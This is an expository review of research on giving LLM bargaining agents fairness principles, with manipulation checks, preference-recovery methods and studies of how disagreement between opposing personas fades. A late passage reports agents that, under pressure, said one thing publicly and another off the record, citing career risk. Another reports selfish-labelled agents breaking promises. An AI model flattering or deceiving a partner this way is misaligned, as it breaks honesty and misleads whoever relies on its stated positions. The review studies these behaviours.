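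### A weight on other people's payoffs

Psychologists have a numerical way to describe how much a person cares about others, called social value orientation. The standard test has six questions, each with nine ways to allocate points between oneself and a stranger. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, give the formula that turns the answers into an angle:

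SVO = arctan[(average points for the other − 50) / (average points for oneself − 50)]

Angles above 57.15 degrees count as altruistic, those from 22.45 to 57.15 as cooperative (or prosocial), those from −12.04 to 22.45 as individualistic, and those below −12.04 as competitive. Someone who always takes the most for themselves, and breaks ties in the stranger's favor, scores about 8 degrees.

Different principles can produce the same angle. On the test's six questions, a person who always chooses the smallest gap between the two payoffs scores 37 degrees. A person who wants the largest total also scores 37 if they favour themselves on the first question, where all the totals are practically equal. Telling an agent only that its angle is 37 degrees therefore doesn't specify whether it should aim for equality or the largest total.

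Saponara and colleagues tested whether such a profile changes how models play the centipede game. Two players take turns with a pot that starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each time someone passes. Instead of passing, a player can end the game by taking 75 percent of the pot and leaving the rest to the other. If they pass on all six turns, they get nothing in one version and split the pot equally in the other. In either version, purely self-interested players who reason backwards from the end should end the game on the first turn.

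The study compared eight models, four from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, with 164 people who had played the first version and 162 who had played the second. Each system prompt contained one of 56 sets of test answers from the human sample, the resulting angle, its category and an instruction to act accordingly. The researchers weighted the results by how common each profile was in the human sample.

| Final outcome if nobody stops | Average error with no profile | Average error with profiles | Models that a coin-flipping agent beat |
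|---|---|---|---|
| Both get nothing | 0.32 | 0.24 | 6 of 8 |
| Equal split | 0.46 | 0.28 | 3 of 8 |

The error is the average difference between a model's probability of stopping at each turn and the human probability. More prosocial profiles made the models less likely to stop, except on the last turn of the first version, where passing would leave both players with nothing. The models thus applied a description of generosity sensibly to a different game. But many of them still played quite unlike people, as the comparison with coin flips shows. GPT-5.4 Mini had the best fit in the equal-split version even though it passed a comprehension test on the rules less than 23 percent of the time, so a good fit doesn't show that a model understood the game. The prompt also combines examples, a number, a label and an order, and the experiment can't show which of them changed the models' behavior.

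Wording matters especially when the prompt gives only a number and a label. Faulkner and colleagues gave some of their leaders an angle, such as 25.10 degrees, along with definitions of the four categories. With GPT-4.1, leaders with a competitive angle took an average of 49 tons of fish a month when they led throughout, compared with 3.85 tons for prosocial leaders. The instruction clearly affected greed, but the prompt defines a prosocial person as someone who wants both sides to do well "or ensure fairness and equality in outcomes", which adds an egalitarian principle that the angle doesn't contain.

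Labelling an agent as selfish also changes other behaviour. In *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (2025), agents described as "Proself" delivered less than they had promised significantly more often than "Prosocial" ones. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), agents managed a simulated colony on Mars, and those with low angles rejected more trades and more often asked for more than they offered. An agent can value its own payoff highly and still keep its word, so dishonesty goes beyond the instruction, though perhaps people would expect it.

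None of this helps with desert. On the usual reading, an agent with angle θ that gets x of the $100 and leaves the rest to the other party values the result at

x · cos θ + (100 − x) · sin θ

Contributions don't appear in this expression, so the agent would want the same division if A had brought in $20 and B $80. The expression can't make the agent prefer equal shares either. Below 45 degrees the agent does best by taking all $100, above 45 it does best by giving everything away, and at exactly 45 it is indifferent between all divisions. A preference for equality needs another term, such as the one *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) adds, which lowers the value of an outcome as the gap between the payoffs grows. A desert-based preference needs a fair share calculated from the record of contributions, like the s in Birkeland and Tungodden's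 formula.

### A matched pair of instructions

When two instructions differ in length or tone as well as in the principle they express, any of these differences could explain the result. In the hospital experiment, for example, one agent is given academic philosophy to read, while its biased opponent is bluntly ordered to state its prejudices openly.

For the 80/20 division, a researcher could write the egalitarian instruction like this:

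> You believe that a fair division gives each party the same share of the total, whatever amount each party brought in. The two shares must add up to the total. Propose the division you consider fair and explain why. You decide whether to accept any other division.

The desert-based instruction differs only in its second sentence:

> You hold the following view of fairness. A fair division gives each party a share of the total proportional to the amount it brought in. The two shares must add up to the total. Propose the division that you consider fair and explain why. You decide whether to accept any other division.

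Both have 52 words. Each phrase has a purpose:

- **"You hold the following view"** assigns the principle without a doctrine, a job or a nationality. It also makes the view the agent's own. When Saponara and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the six-question test, its answers were self-interested when it chose for itself and prosocial when it predicted what a participant would choose.
- **"Fairness"** appears in both instructions because the word may soften an agent. *Sharing the Road* (2026), in which agents bargain over road space for automated and human-driven vehicles, suggests that fairness-oriented objectives may encourage more accommodating positions than aggressive ones. If only one agent had the word, it might concede more for that reason alone.
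- **"Each party"** makes the principle apply to both sides, so the researcher can give the same text to A or B. "You deserve half" would be a demand, not a principle.
- **"The same share"** and **"proportional to"** supply the arithmetic, which gives $50 each or $80 and $20.
- **"Whatever amount each party brought in"** tells the egalitarian that unequal contributions are no reason for unequal shares. It also ensures that both instructions mention contributions, since merely mentioning them might affect the bargaining.
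- **"Brought in"** points to the dollar amounts in the record, and leaves no room to argue about effort or talent.
- **"Must add up to the total"** excludes an equal split of $1 each.
- **"Explain why"** gets the principle into the conversation at least once.
- **"You decide whether to accept"** leaves concessions to the model, so that they count as a finding.

The pair is still not perfectly balanced. For example, "whatever" may sound more dismissive than "proportional", so the researcher should repeat the experiment with paraphrases.

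If the researcher now adds "Never accept less than your fair share" to both instructions, a desert-based A needs at least $80 and an egalitarian B at least $50. No deal is possible if both obey, whatever they say to each other. In Birkeland and Tungodden's formula, the added sentence effectively makes β, the weight on fairness, infinite, whereas the average values for people leave room for a deal.

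The extra sentence also distorts the principle. An agent that believes in equal shares should object to receiving $60 as well as $40, because either way someone gets less than half. "Never accept less" excludes only the $40, so it gives the agent a minimum that a bargainer with no interest in fairness could also have. A researcher who wants to study stubbornness can add the sentence to both instructions in half of the runs and compare the two halves to separate its effect from that of the principles.

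## Checking that an agent acts on its principle

Suppose agent A receives the desert-based instruction and a record that credits it with $80 of the $100. It writes a paragraph about why contributions matter, then proposes $50 each. Agent B, an egalitarian, accepts at once. The researcher records an easy agreement between a mixed pair, although both agents acted as egalitarians.

Failures like this make conflicting principles look less harmful than they are. Suppose pairs in a real conflict fail to agree 40 percent of the time and other pairs 5 percent. If 30 percent of the desert-based agents actually split equally, mixed pairs will fail only 29.5 percent of the time. A careful experiment therefore includes a manipulation check, which tests, separately from the main outcome, whether the instruction changed what the researcher meant it to change.

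A researcher can run three such checks before the agents meet:

| Check | What the researcher does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent says | Asks which division is fair, and why | The agent may say one thing and choose another |
| What it chooses alone | Asks it to divide the money with no partner to persuade or please | A single choice can fit several principles |
| What its choices imply | Varies the record and works out which preference best fits all the choices | The answer depends on which preferences the researcher's formula allows |

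For equal shares and shares by contribution, the third check needs only one number. Let c be the amount that A brought in out of $100, and suppose that an agent gives A

(1 − w) · 50 + w · c

dollars. An egalitarian has a w of 0 and a desert-based agent has a w of 1. An agent that gives A $65 on the 80/20 record has a w of 0.5, halfway between the two. One record isn't enough, because an agent that gives A $80 whatever the record says also seems to have a w of 1. The researcher has to change c and see whether A's share moves with it.

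### Reasons that change while choices don't

Asking an agent for its view is the easiest check, but the answer can be misleading. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) had 17 fairly small models play the ultimatum game for €40. Proposers chose between offering €20 and €8. Every responder had to accept or reject the €8 offer. Each prompt assigned a level from 1 to 5 of what psychologists call the dark factor, a general readiness to pursue one's own interests at others' expense. An agent at level 1 rarely harmed others and put fairness and cooperation before personal gain, while one at level 5 was ruthless.

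The prompts had a large effect on proposers, whose share of equal offers fell from 91 percent at level 1 to 17 percent at level 5. Responders accepted about 80 percent of the time, with no steady trend across the levels. But their written justifications changed with the level, especially in how they discussed fairness. Anyone who read only the justifications would have concluded that the prompts worked in both roles.

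Ferraz and colleagues infer that the models adopted their assigned personalities in language but not in motivation. Two features of the design weaken that inference. The prompt asked for the decision before the justification, and because a model writes its answer in order, the justification could not have guided the choice. Accepting the offer is also consistent with both personalities. A ruthless agent should take €8 over nothing, and a kind one might accept to avoid costing the proposer €32, although its concern for fairness is a reason to refuse.

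The human data don't show what responders should have done, because the paper describes the data inconsistently. It states that people with higher dark-factor scores accept unfair offers more readily, but it quotes an odds ratio of 0.40, which would mean they accept them less readily.

An agent's reasons also depend on how the researcher asks the question. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, cast each model as one of four pirates sharing ten items of treasure, and examined the reasoning that three of the models wrote before answering. When the models saw only their own items and had to say whether their share was acceptable, 75 to 100 percent of their reasoning was about whether they had at least a quarter of the total value. When they saw everybody's items and could swap with another pirate, they reasoned about their own gain in 65 to 97 percent of responses, except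 in divisions where they already preferred their own share to everyone else's. An agent in the $100 task could likewise appeal to one standard when asked whether $50 is acceptable and to another when making an offer.

### Recognising a fair division and finding one

Choices are better evidence than reasons, but an agent can make the wrong choice because the problem is too hard. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models from 2024 to share out goods that nobody could split. In one problem, two people value three goods as follows:

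| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |

A model can maximize the total by considering each good separately and giving it to whoever values it more, which leaves the two people with 80 and 40. Perfect equality is harder to find. Apart from giving nobody anything, the only way to achieve it is to throw away good 2 and give good 3 to the first person and good 1 to the second, so that each gets 35.

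Hosseini and Khanna told the models that they cared about a particular notion of fairness or efficiency, then asked them to make each division 100 times. The table gives the percentage of answers that satisfied the assigned notion, averaged over four problems. "No envy" means nobody prefers another person's share to their own.

| The persona cares about | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
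|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect equality | 17.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| The worst-off person | 37.3 | 30.8 | 15.8 | 4.8 |
| No envy | 26.3 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 6.3 |
| The largest total | 67.3 | 99.8 | 64.8 | 68.0 |

When the researchers dropped the persona and told GPT-4o outright to equalise the payoffs, it succeeded 17.3 percent of the time, practically the same as before, so the wording was not the main problem.

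GPT-4o and Claude were much better at recognising equal divisions than at finding them. In another test, Hosseini and Khanna gave the models no persona and asked them to pick the fairest division from a short list. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60 percent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so more than 70 percent of the time in four of them. These two models apparently considered equality fair but couldn't find the division that achieved it. Their explanations support this, since they describe handing out goods one by one to people who value them highly. Gemini and Llama almost never picked the equal division even from a list, so the difficulty of finding it can't fully explain their results.

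The success of the persona that favours the largest total is also weak evidence that the models follow personas. All four models tended to maximise the total even when the researchers asked simply for "an allocation", without mentioning fairness, so this persona roughly matches their default behaviour.

Dividing $100 by contribution takes one multiplication, and current models are far better at arithmetic than these four models. An agent that gets the 80/20 division wrong can probably calculate the correct split. But the same instruction might fail if the researcher replaced the money with a house, a car and a painting.

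Han and colleagues tried personas on newer models with a simpler question, whether the agent found its own share acceptable. The agent was one of four people sharing a pool of items won in a competition. The researchers inserted one sentence, either "You are a generous person who cares about the well-being of others" or a selfish counterpart. Neither sentence consistently raised or lowered acceptance. The generous one often made models more willing to accept shares that met only a weak standard of fairness. But it made Google's Gemini 2.5 models less willing to accept some larger shares, including bundles worth at least half of the pool.

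Generosity could explain both effects. A generous winner might be content with little, and might object to taking half of a prize that four people have to share. The researchers can't tell whether such an answer follows the persona, because the persona doesn't specify what a generous person should find acceptable. Some other changes are harder to reconcile with the persona. The selfish sentence made Gemma 3 27B more willing to accept divisions that gave it no reason for envy, which is odd for an agent that is supposed to maximize its own share.

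### Measures that miss the principle

A researcher also needs a measure that gives the best score to the division the principle recommends. The hospital experiment shows why this matters. Chaki and colleagues generated 50 groups of eight patients. For each of six ethical doctrines, they ran two debates about each group, one against a partner with no doctrine and one against a prejudiced partner, for a total of 600 debates. Only the first agent received a doctrine, through passages retrieved from philosophy books.

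If the passages had worked as intended, each agent should have scored best on its own doctrine's measure. The table gives these agents' average scores after debates with the partner that had no doctrine. Prioritarians give more weight to benefits that go to people who are worse off, Rawlsians focus on whoever is worst off, and care ethicists stress dependency and relationships.

| Texts the agent received | Utilitarian measure (higher is better) | Egalitarian measure (lower is better) | Rawlsian measure (higher is better) | Care measure (higher is better) |
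|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5.170 | 0.268 | 0.504 | 0.905 |
| Egalitarian | 5.107 | 0.264 | 0.673 | 0.946 |
| Rawlsian | 4.938 | 0.302 | 0.668 | 0.782 |
| Prioritarian | 5.541 | 0.227 | 0.743 | 0.742 |
| Care ethics | 5.395 | 0.131 | 0.703 | 0.934 |

In these four columns, no agent came first on the measure for its own principle. The utilitarian measure multiplies each patient's chance of survival by the share of that patient's needs that the allocation meets, and adds up the results. The agent with utilitarian texts scored 5.17 on this measure, behind the agents with prioritarian texts (5.54) and care ethics texts. The Rawlsian agent came fourth of five at looking after the worst-off patient.

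Chaki and colleagues suggest that the models lean towards prioritarianism whatever text they are given. The experiment doesn't establish this, partly because it scores allocations that the agents made after three rounds of argument. The agent with no doctrine scored 5.454 on the utilitarian measure when it debated the prioritarian agent, better than the utilitarian agent ever scored. This suggests that a score can reflect the debate as much as the doctrine. In one debate that the paper prints in full, the share of the worst-off patient's needs that the utilitarian agent met fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.25 in the last. By the last round, the agent was also allocating 50 units of a drug although the hospital had only 45.

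The statistical tests compare each agent with its partner, so they can't show whether the gap between 5.17 and 5.54 is larger than chance would produce.

One problem with the measures is that they use low variance in met needs to score libertarianism. Nozick judges a distribution by how people came to hold what they have, and that history can justify any amount of inequality. In the $100 task, the measure would give the top score to an agent that ignored libertarianism and gave A and B $50 each, because the variance would be zero. An agent that followed libertarianism perfectly would let them keep the $80 and $20 they brought in, and would appear to fail because the variance would be 900. The main results omit the libertarian agent's scores, so readers can't see how the measure worked in practice.

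The egalitarian measure is closer to its principle but too narrow, because it is a Gini coefficient of nursing hours alone. The standard hospital has 80 nursing hours a week for eight patients. An agent could give each patient ten hours and get a perfect score, even if it gave every intensive-care bed to wealthy patients.

A researcher can catch such errors before running any model by working out each principle's recommended division by hand, scoring it on every measure, and confirming that it ranks first with no ties. In the $100 task, the distance in dollars from the recommended share passes this test for both principles.

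### Working back from choices to preferences

An agent that gives A $70 on the 80/20 record may hold a compromise principle, or it may have made a mistake. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026) presents a method for separating preferences from errors by estimating both together. The researchers tested it on three recent models with about 30 billion parameters each (Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8), using personas whose intended preferences they had chosen.

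They assumed that an agent values an outcome according to the formula

U = {m · [(1 − a) · X + a · Y] − q · |X − Y| + v · E} / 10

X is the agent's money, Y is its partner's money and E is an effect on the environment. The weight m is for money in general, and a is the share of m that goes to the partner's money. The weight q is for equality, and a negative q means the agent likes a gap between the two payoffs. The weight v is for the environment. The absolute values of m, q and v add up to 1. Dividing by 10, the number of tokens each player receives per round, only sets the scale.

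The researchers wrote 24 profiles. Some put all the weight on one concern, while others divided it evenly between two or three. They set a to 0, 0.5 or 1, and had the agent dislike inequality in some profiles and seek it in others. One profile gave the agent no concerns, so 23 have a target to recover. The prompts described these priorities in ordinary words and left the agent to work out what they meant for its choices.

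Each agent then played three games against a scripted partner, and the prompt stated the partner's rule. The agent chose a number from 0 to 10 in every round. In the public goods game, contributing tokens costs the contributor money but raises the combined total. In the collective-risk game, the players may lose money if together they contribute less than a threshold. In the common-pool game, they draw on a shared stock that collapses if they take too much.

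A single choice in such a game is hard to interpret. Suppose that each token an agent contributes returns 0.4 tokens to it and 0.8 to its partner, that the partner contributes nothing, and that the game lasts one round. A selfish agent contributes nothing. So does an agent that cares only about equality, because both players start with 10 tokens and any contribution would create a gap. If the agent starts with 7 extra tokens, the selfish agent still contributes nothing, but the egalitarian agent contributes 5, which leaves both players with 14, and an agent that cares only about its partner contributes all 10. The researchers therefore used 500 different scenarios per game, with varying starting gaps, returns, partners and numbers of rounds. They ran 100 of them ten times each to see how consistent each agent was.

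The estimation then works as follows:

1. Take one candidate set of weights and calculate how good each possible action would be for an agent with those weights, given the partner's rule and the rounds still to come.
2. Turn these values into probabilities. Each action's probability is proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. With β at 20, the selfish agent in the example is 3.3 times as likely to contribute nothing as to contribute one token.
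3. Allow for other habits, namely caring less about later rounds, looking only one round ahead, repeating the last action and sometimes choosing at random.
4. Multiply together the probabilities that the candidate assigns to everything the agent actually did. If the agent contributed 4 tokens and the candidate gave that a probability of 0.3, the choice contributes a factor of 0.3.
5. Repeat this for many candidates, and combine the results with prior assumptions that treat all weights as equally plausible and expect agents to plan fairly well. The output is a range of plausible weights for each agent.

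A low contribution can come from selfishness or short-sightedness. The method allows for both explanations, so its range is wider when the choices fit both.

The recovered weights correlated strongly with the intended ones, at 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool game. The researchers also gave every agent 15 tests of the kind that economists and psychologists use to measure preferences, mostly choices between ways of dividing money or helping the environment, with no other player to respond. The correlation on these tests was 0.83.

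A high correlation doesn't mean that the numbers match, however. Some of the average estimates were well off target:

| Weight | Intended | Recovered from games | Recovered from tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality (q) | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Equality (q) | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Equality (q) | −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| Partner's share of the money weight (a) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Partner's share of the money weight (a) | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
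| Money (m) | 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money (m) | 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money (m) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

Agents with a single overriding concern acted on it, but smaller differences in how agents were meant to weigh their concerns mostly didn't show in their behavior. In the games, agents whose profiles gave money a third of the weight behaved on average much like those whose profiles gave it half. These departures from the intended preferences weren't just noise, because a version of the model that fixed the preferences at their intended values and estimated only the errors predicted new choices less well than the version that estimated both.

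The same instruction could also have different effects in different games. Agents meant to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.42 in the common-pool game. An instruction that passes a check in one task can therefore fail in another, so it makes sense to check agents on the task they will bargain over.

When the models had no persona, the 15 tests predicted their play poorly. In the tests, all three models valued the partner's money about as much as their own and gave the environment a high weight, but in every game they gave the partner's money almost no weight. The researchers then used the test results to predict choices in the last round of each game, when the agents had no later rounds to plan for. In all nine combinations of model and game, the agents earned more for themselves than the tests predicted. Estimates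 from another game were usually a better guide than the tests, especially for the money and environmental weights.

This suggests that relying on solo choices is risky, because a model that divides money generously between itself and a passive stranger may behave differently once another player can affect the result. The evidence is limited, since the researchers used only one wording for each persona and the partners were scripts that couldn't argue. To test a desert-based agent, a researcher would also have to replace the gap between the two payoffs with the gap between what the agent gets and what it deserves for its contribution.

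### Why some instructions work

Personas worked in some of these experiments and failed in others, sometimes with the same models. One difference is whether the instruction implies a single answer. A ruthless proposer who expects acceptance should keep €32, and the proposers' behaviour changed accordingly. A kind responder has reasons both to accept €8 and to refuse it, and a generous prizewinner has no rule for judging a share. When an instruction doesn't imply a single answer, a flat or erratic result is not evidence of whether the agent followed it.

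The agent must also be able to find the allocation its principle favours. In Horton's study, GPT-3 mostly followed its one-sentence instructions, but it only had to choose between two listed payoffs. Models that could pick out a perfectly equal division of goods from a list failed to find one when they had to search through the possible bundles themselves.

Instructions that give one concern all the weight seem to work better than instructions to balance several. The clearest evidence comes from the "single overriding concern" profiles, because the researchers tested them with the same models, games and method as the mixed profiles. Comparisons across papers are much weaker evidence. For example, Hosseini and Khanna tested models from 2024, and a current model might find many of the divisions that those models missed.

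Each of the two 52-word instructions for the $100 task leads to one way of dividing the money, needs little arithmetic and states a single principle, which should make it easy to follow. If an agent still fails to follow one, the most likely explanation is a competing habit, such as splitting things equally or pleasing the other party.

### A check for the 80/20 division

The simplest check is to have each instructed agent divide the money alone, first as a third party and then as A and as B. A third party has nothing to gain, so the agent's first division shows how it understands the principle. Comparing that division with the ones it makes as A and B shows whether having a stake changes its answer.

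Having a stake in a division can lead a model to give itself more or less. In one of Hosseini and Khanna's problems, GPT-4o's most common division gave the third person goods worth 43 when the model was an outsider and 52 when it played that person. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave the third person 43 as an outsider, but only 23 when it played that person. People's answers to a similar pair of problems didn't differ significantly.

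The researcher can use four records, with contributions of 80/20, 20/80, 60/40 and 50/50. The first two show whether the agent is dividing the money by contribution or just favouring A. The third tests whether it does the arithmetic or just remembers 80/20 as a typical unequal split. For the fourth, both principles give a split of $50 each, so any other answer suggests the agent has misunderstood the task.

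Each combination of instruction, record and position needs about 100 fresh conversations, half mentioning A first and half mentioning B first. The researcher should also run every combination of record and position with no instruction, to find the model's default. If the model proposes equal shares by default, an egalitarian agent will pass the check even if its instruction has no effect. With two instructions and the default, the check takes about 3,600 short conversations.

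The request for an answer should have the same wording and format in the check as in the bargaining. When Hosseini and Khanna made the models give their division in a fixed computer-readable format from the start, the most common answer changed in three of ten problems for GPT-4o and seven of ten for Claude.

The researcher has to set the pass mark before seeing any answers. A reasonable one is that at least 95 of the 100 answers in each combination fall within $2 of the recommended share. The margin has to be small because the two principles are only $10 apart on the 60/40 record. The researcher also can't average across seats, because that can hide overclaiming. A desert-based agent that keeps $95 in A's seat and gives A only $65 in B's seat overclaims by $15 each time, yet A's average share is still the recommended $80.

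The pattern of answers helps to diagnose a failure. These are some possible results for a desert-based agent on the 80/20 record, with A's share in each column:

| As a third party | In A's seat | In B's seat | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $80 | $80 | It follows the principle |
| $50 | $50 | $50 | It splits equally despite the instruction |
| $80 | $80 | $50 | It follows the principle only when that pays |
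| $80 | $95 | $65 | It claims more than its principle allows |
| $80 | $65 | $95 | It gives money away when it has a stake |

A short series of offers can then measure how firmly the agent holds its principle. The researcher offers A $50, $55, $60 and so on, each in a fresh conversation, and notes the lowest amount that it usually accepts. In Birkeland and Tungodden's formula, a party that considers a share s fair and will go no lower than x has a β of

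x / (s − x)²

with both shares as fractions of the whole. A desert-based A that will go down to $54 has a β of 8, while one that stops at $70 has a β of 70. These answers have no pass mark, because the instruction leaves the decision to accept up to the agent.

If an instruction fails, the researcher should reword it and repeat the whole check before any bargaining starts. Excluding the individual agents that fail, as experimenters often do with human subjects, makes little sense with copies of a model, because each conversation starts afresh. A pass shows how the model tends to respond to an instruction in a given seat, but the copy that later bargains may still not follow its principle. If each agent follows its principle 95 percent of the time, both agents in a pair will do so about 90 percent of the time.

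The first offer in each negotiation is another test, because the agent makes it before its partner has written anything. Comparing these offers with the solo answers shows whether the mere presence of another player has changed the agent's behaviour. An agent can pass every solo check and still drop its values in its first conversation, so later messages need checking too.

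## Whether the disagreement survives conversation

Suppose both agents in the 80/20 task pass every solo check. In the first round, the desert-based A asks for $80 and the egalitarian B asks for $50, so the researcher knows what they disagree about. The agents then read each other's messages. If each message is 100 words, by the fifth round A's context contains 400 words of its own in favour of contribution, 400 words from B in favour of equality, and one 52-word instruction. Both agents also run on the same model, so they share a default norm that may pull them towards the same division.

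The disagreement can disappear in three ways. An agent gives way when it adopts its partner's principle in response to arguments or pressure. It drifts when its principle fades as the conversation gets longer, whatever the partner writes. In surface agreement, the agent says it agrees, but another measure suggests it still favours its original division.

An agent can make a concession without changing its view of what is fair. If A accepts $65 while still considering $80 fair, it has kept its principle and the two agents have bargained successfully. If A accepts $50 because it now considers equal shares fair, the disagreement has ended and both agents are egalitarians. To tell these cases apart, the researcher can privately ask A what it considers fair before each message. The software should keep these questions and answers out of the conversation so that they don't influence later messages.

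| What A proposes for itself | What A privately calls fair | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | $80 | It is holding its position |
| $65 | $80 | It has made a concession |
| $50, adding that equal shares are fair | $80 | Surface agreement |
| $50, straight after a new argument from B | $50 | It has given way |
| A little less each round, without new arguments | A little less each round | It is drifting |

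### Ten rounds between opposing personas

In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to this one, but with no money to divide. They gave two copies of a model opposing personas and had them discuss a choice between two options for ten rounds. Both copies wrote at the same time and ended each message with "A" or "B", which the software removed before the other copy read the message. The choices came from five datasets covering personal traits such as impulsiveness, managers' dilemmas between meeting a goal and avoiding harm, an AI's desire for wealth, its willingness to cooperate with copies of itself, and international opinion surveys. The main experiments used three open models with 9 to 14 billion parameters, much weaker than the best current models.

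The personas often failed to create any disagreement. Simhi and colleagues wanted to study how agreement forms, so their results cover only conversations that began in disagreement. The last column below is the product of the other two, so it is only approximate.

| Model | Began in disagreement | Of these, ended in disagreement | Disagreed at both ends, out of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
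| Ministral 3 14B | 42.5% | 18.4% | about 8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 42.6% | 25.1% | about 11% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 69.2% | 60.9% | about 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (extra test) | 68.7% | 22.3% | about 15% |

The prompts made it easy for agents to give way. Every request for an answer included the statement that "it is natural and good to revise based on strong arguments", and in two of the five datasets the personas only "currently lean" towards one side. Under the firmer personas about wealth and cooperation, agents were to change sides only for a specific, concrete reason. The agents also had to avoid repeating themselves, and an agent with one short principle would soon run out of new things to say in its defence. These rules may therefore have produced more agreement than an ordinary negotiation would.

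The final letters can also be misleading. In 48 percent of Ministral's conversations, both copies changed their answers in the same round at least once. If they disagreed before such a switch, they still disagreed afterwards, but with their positions swapped. In one conversation printed in the paper, the copies discuss what an AI should charge for solving world hunger, with "nothing" as option A and "at least $200 an hour" as option B. One persona values wealth and the other doesn't, yet both copies argued for charging from their first messages. They still chose different letters at first, then swapped letters while continuing to make the same case. Recording only whether the letters differed would have counted this as a disagreement. In the 80/20 task, it is therefore better to record which division each agent supports, not only whether the two agents differ.

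### A formula for how agreement spreads

Simhi and colleagues describe the conversations with a simple model in which a pair either agrees or disagrees in each round. Two switching rates determine what happens next:

- b is the chance that a pair that disagrees in one round will agree in the next.
- a is the chance that a pair that agrees in one round will disagree in the next.

The researchers estimated both by counting switches across many conversations. If p(t) is the proportion of pairs that agree at turn t, then the proportion at the next turn is

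p(t + 1) = (1 − a) · p(t) + b · [1 − p(t)]

The first term covers pairs that continue to agree, and the second covers pairs that newly agree. In the long run, as many pairs fall out as come to agree, and the proportion settles at

π = b / (a + b)

Each turn multiplies the distance from π by

λ = 1 − a − b

Because every pair in the analysis starts in disagreement, p(0) is zero and the chance of agreement at turn t is

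p(t) = π(1 − λ^t)

For example, if b is 0.2 and a is 0.05 (both invented rates), then π is 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8 and λ is 0.75.

| Turn | Pairs that agree | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 35% | 65% |
| 3 | 46% | 54% |
| 5 | 61% | 39% |
| 10 | 75% | 25% |
| Long run | 80% | 20% |

With these rates, just over half of the pairs would still disagree after three turns, and a quarter would after ten. If firmer instructions halved b to 0.1, 74 percent would still disagree after three turns and 46 percent after ten. A researcher who estimates the two rates in a pilot study can calculate how long the conversations can run before most of the assigned disagreement is gone.

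The formula's predictions were off by an average of 7.06 percentage points. Predicting the same level of agreement at every turn was off by 12.22 points, and a more complex model that used the previous two turns was off by 6.26. Knowing whether a pair agreed on the last turn is almost as useful as knowing about the last two.

However, the formula applies the same switching rates to every pair. If some pairs are easier to persuade than others, those pairs agree early and the remaining disagreements are harder to resolve, whereas the formula keeps b constant. Gemma's results suggest such a mixture. On some datasets, a measure of the model's internal activations showed one group of conversations moving towards agreement and a larger group hardly moving.

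### Agreement in words

Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Simhi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect from a copy's activations whether the copy's answer matched its partner's last answer. Within a single conversation, the classifier's readings changed direction in more than half of the rounds. They were too erratic to interpret, so the researchers pooled them across conversations.

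They then compared copies that had just switched to their partner's side with copies in pairs that had agreed from the start. The activations of the two groups were still distinguishable after the switch but became more alike over the next three turns. The copies that switched thus stated their agreement before their activations fully reflected it.

This looks like surface agreement, but the classifier may be detecting a difference in what the copies have read and written rather than any reluctance to agree. A copy that has just switched still has its earlier arguments for the other side in its context, unlike a copy that agreed from the start. Qwen and Gemma also used more hedging phrases after changing sides, but the researchers' list of such phrases includes "change my position" and "convinced me", which would be more common after any change of position.

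Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, looked for surface agreement in what agents wrote. Over five rounds, two copies of one model discussed a decision, such as whether to submit a research paper now or wait. At each turn, an agent gave its position publicly and in an off-the-record answer that its partner never saw. In some versions, one agent had a reason to please the other, such as needing its support for an upcoming grant application.

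Without added pressure, the agents' public and off-the-record positions differed about 3 percent of the time. For an agent under pressure, they differed roughly 40 percent of the time, with rates ranging from about 9 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to over 90 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In some off-the-record answers, agents said they had agreed in public because of career risk or a debt to a sponsor.

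Surface agreement may therefore be rare in a plain 80/20 task, where neither agent depends on the other. A story in which A works for B could make it common, and the researcher might then mistake obedience for a change of principle. But an off-the-record answer is also output, written for a different audience, and, as Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't reveal what a model really believes.

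### Values that never appeared

In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) found that agents far more often failed to act on a principle at all than lost it during conversation. They based about 1,200 personas on people who had answered the World Values Survey, a large international study of beliefs. Each persona had a background, a style of talking and a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and one from concern with survival to concern with self-expression.

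Pairs of agents held about 4,000 conversations on 15 topics, such as retirement ages and the cost of university. Each agent took part in about six and carried a summary of each into the next. Another model judged which values the agents had expressed. Atif and colleagues counted an agent as faithful if it leaned towards its assigned values in its first two conversations, and as having drifted if its position over its whole history was different.

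| Model | Faithful at the outset | Drifted later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

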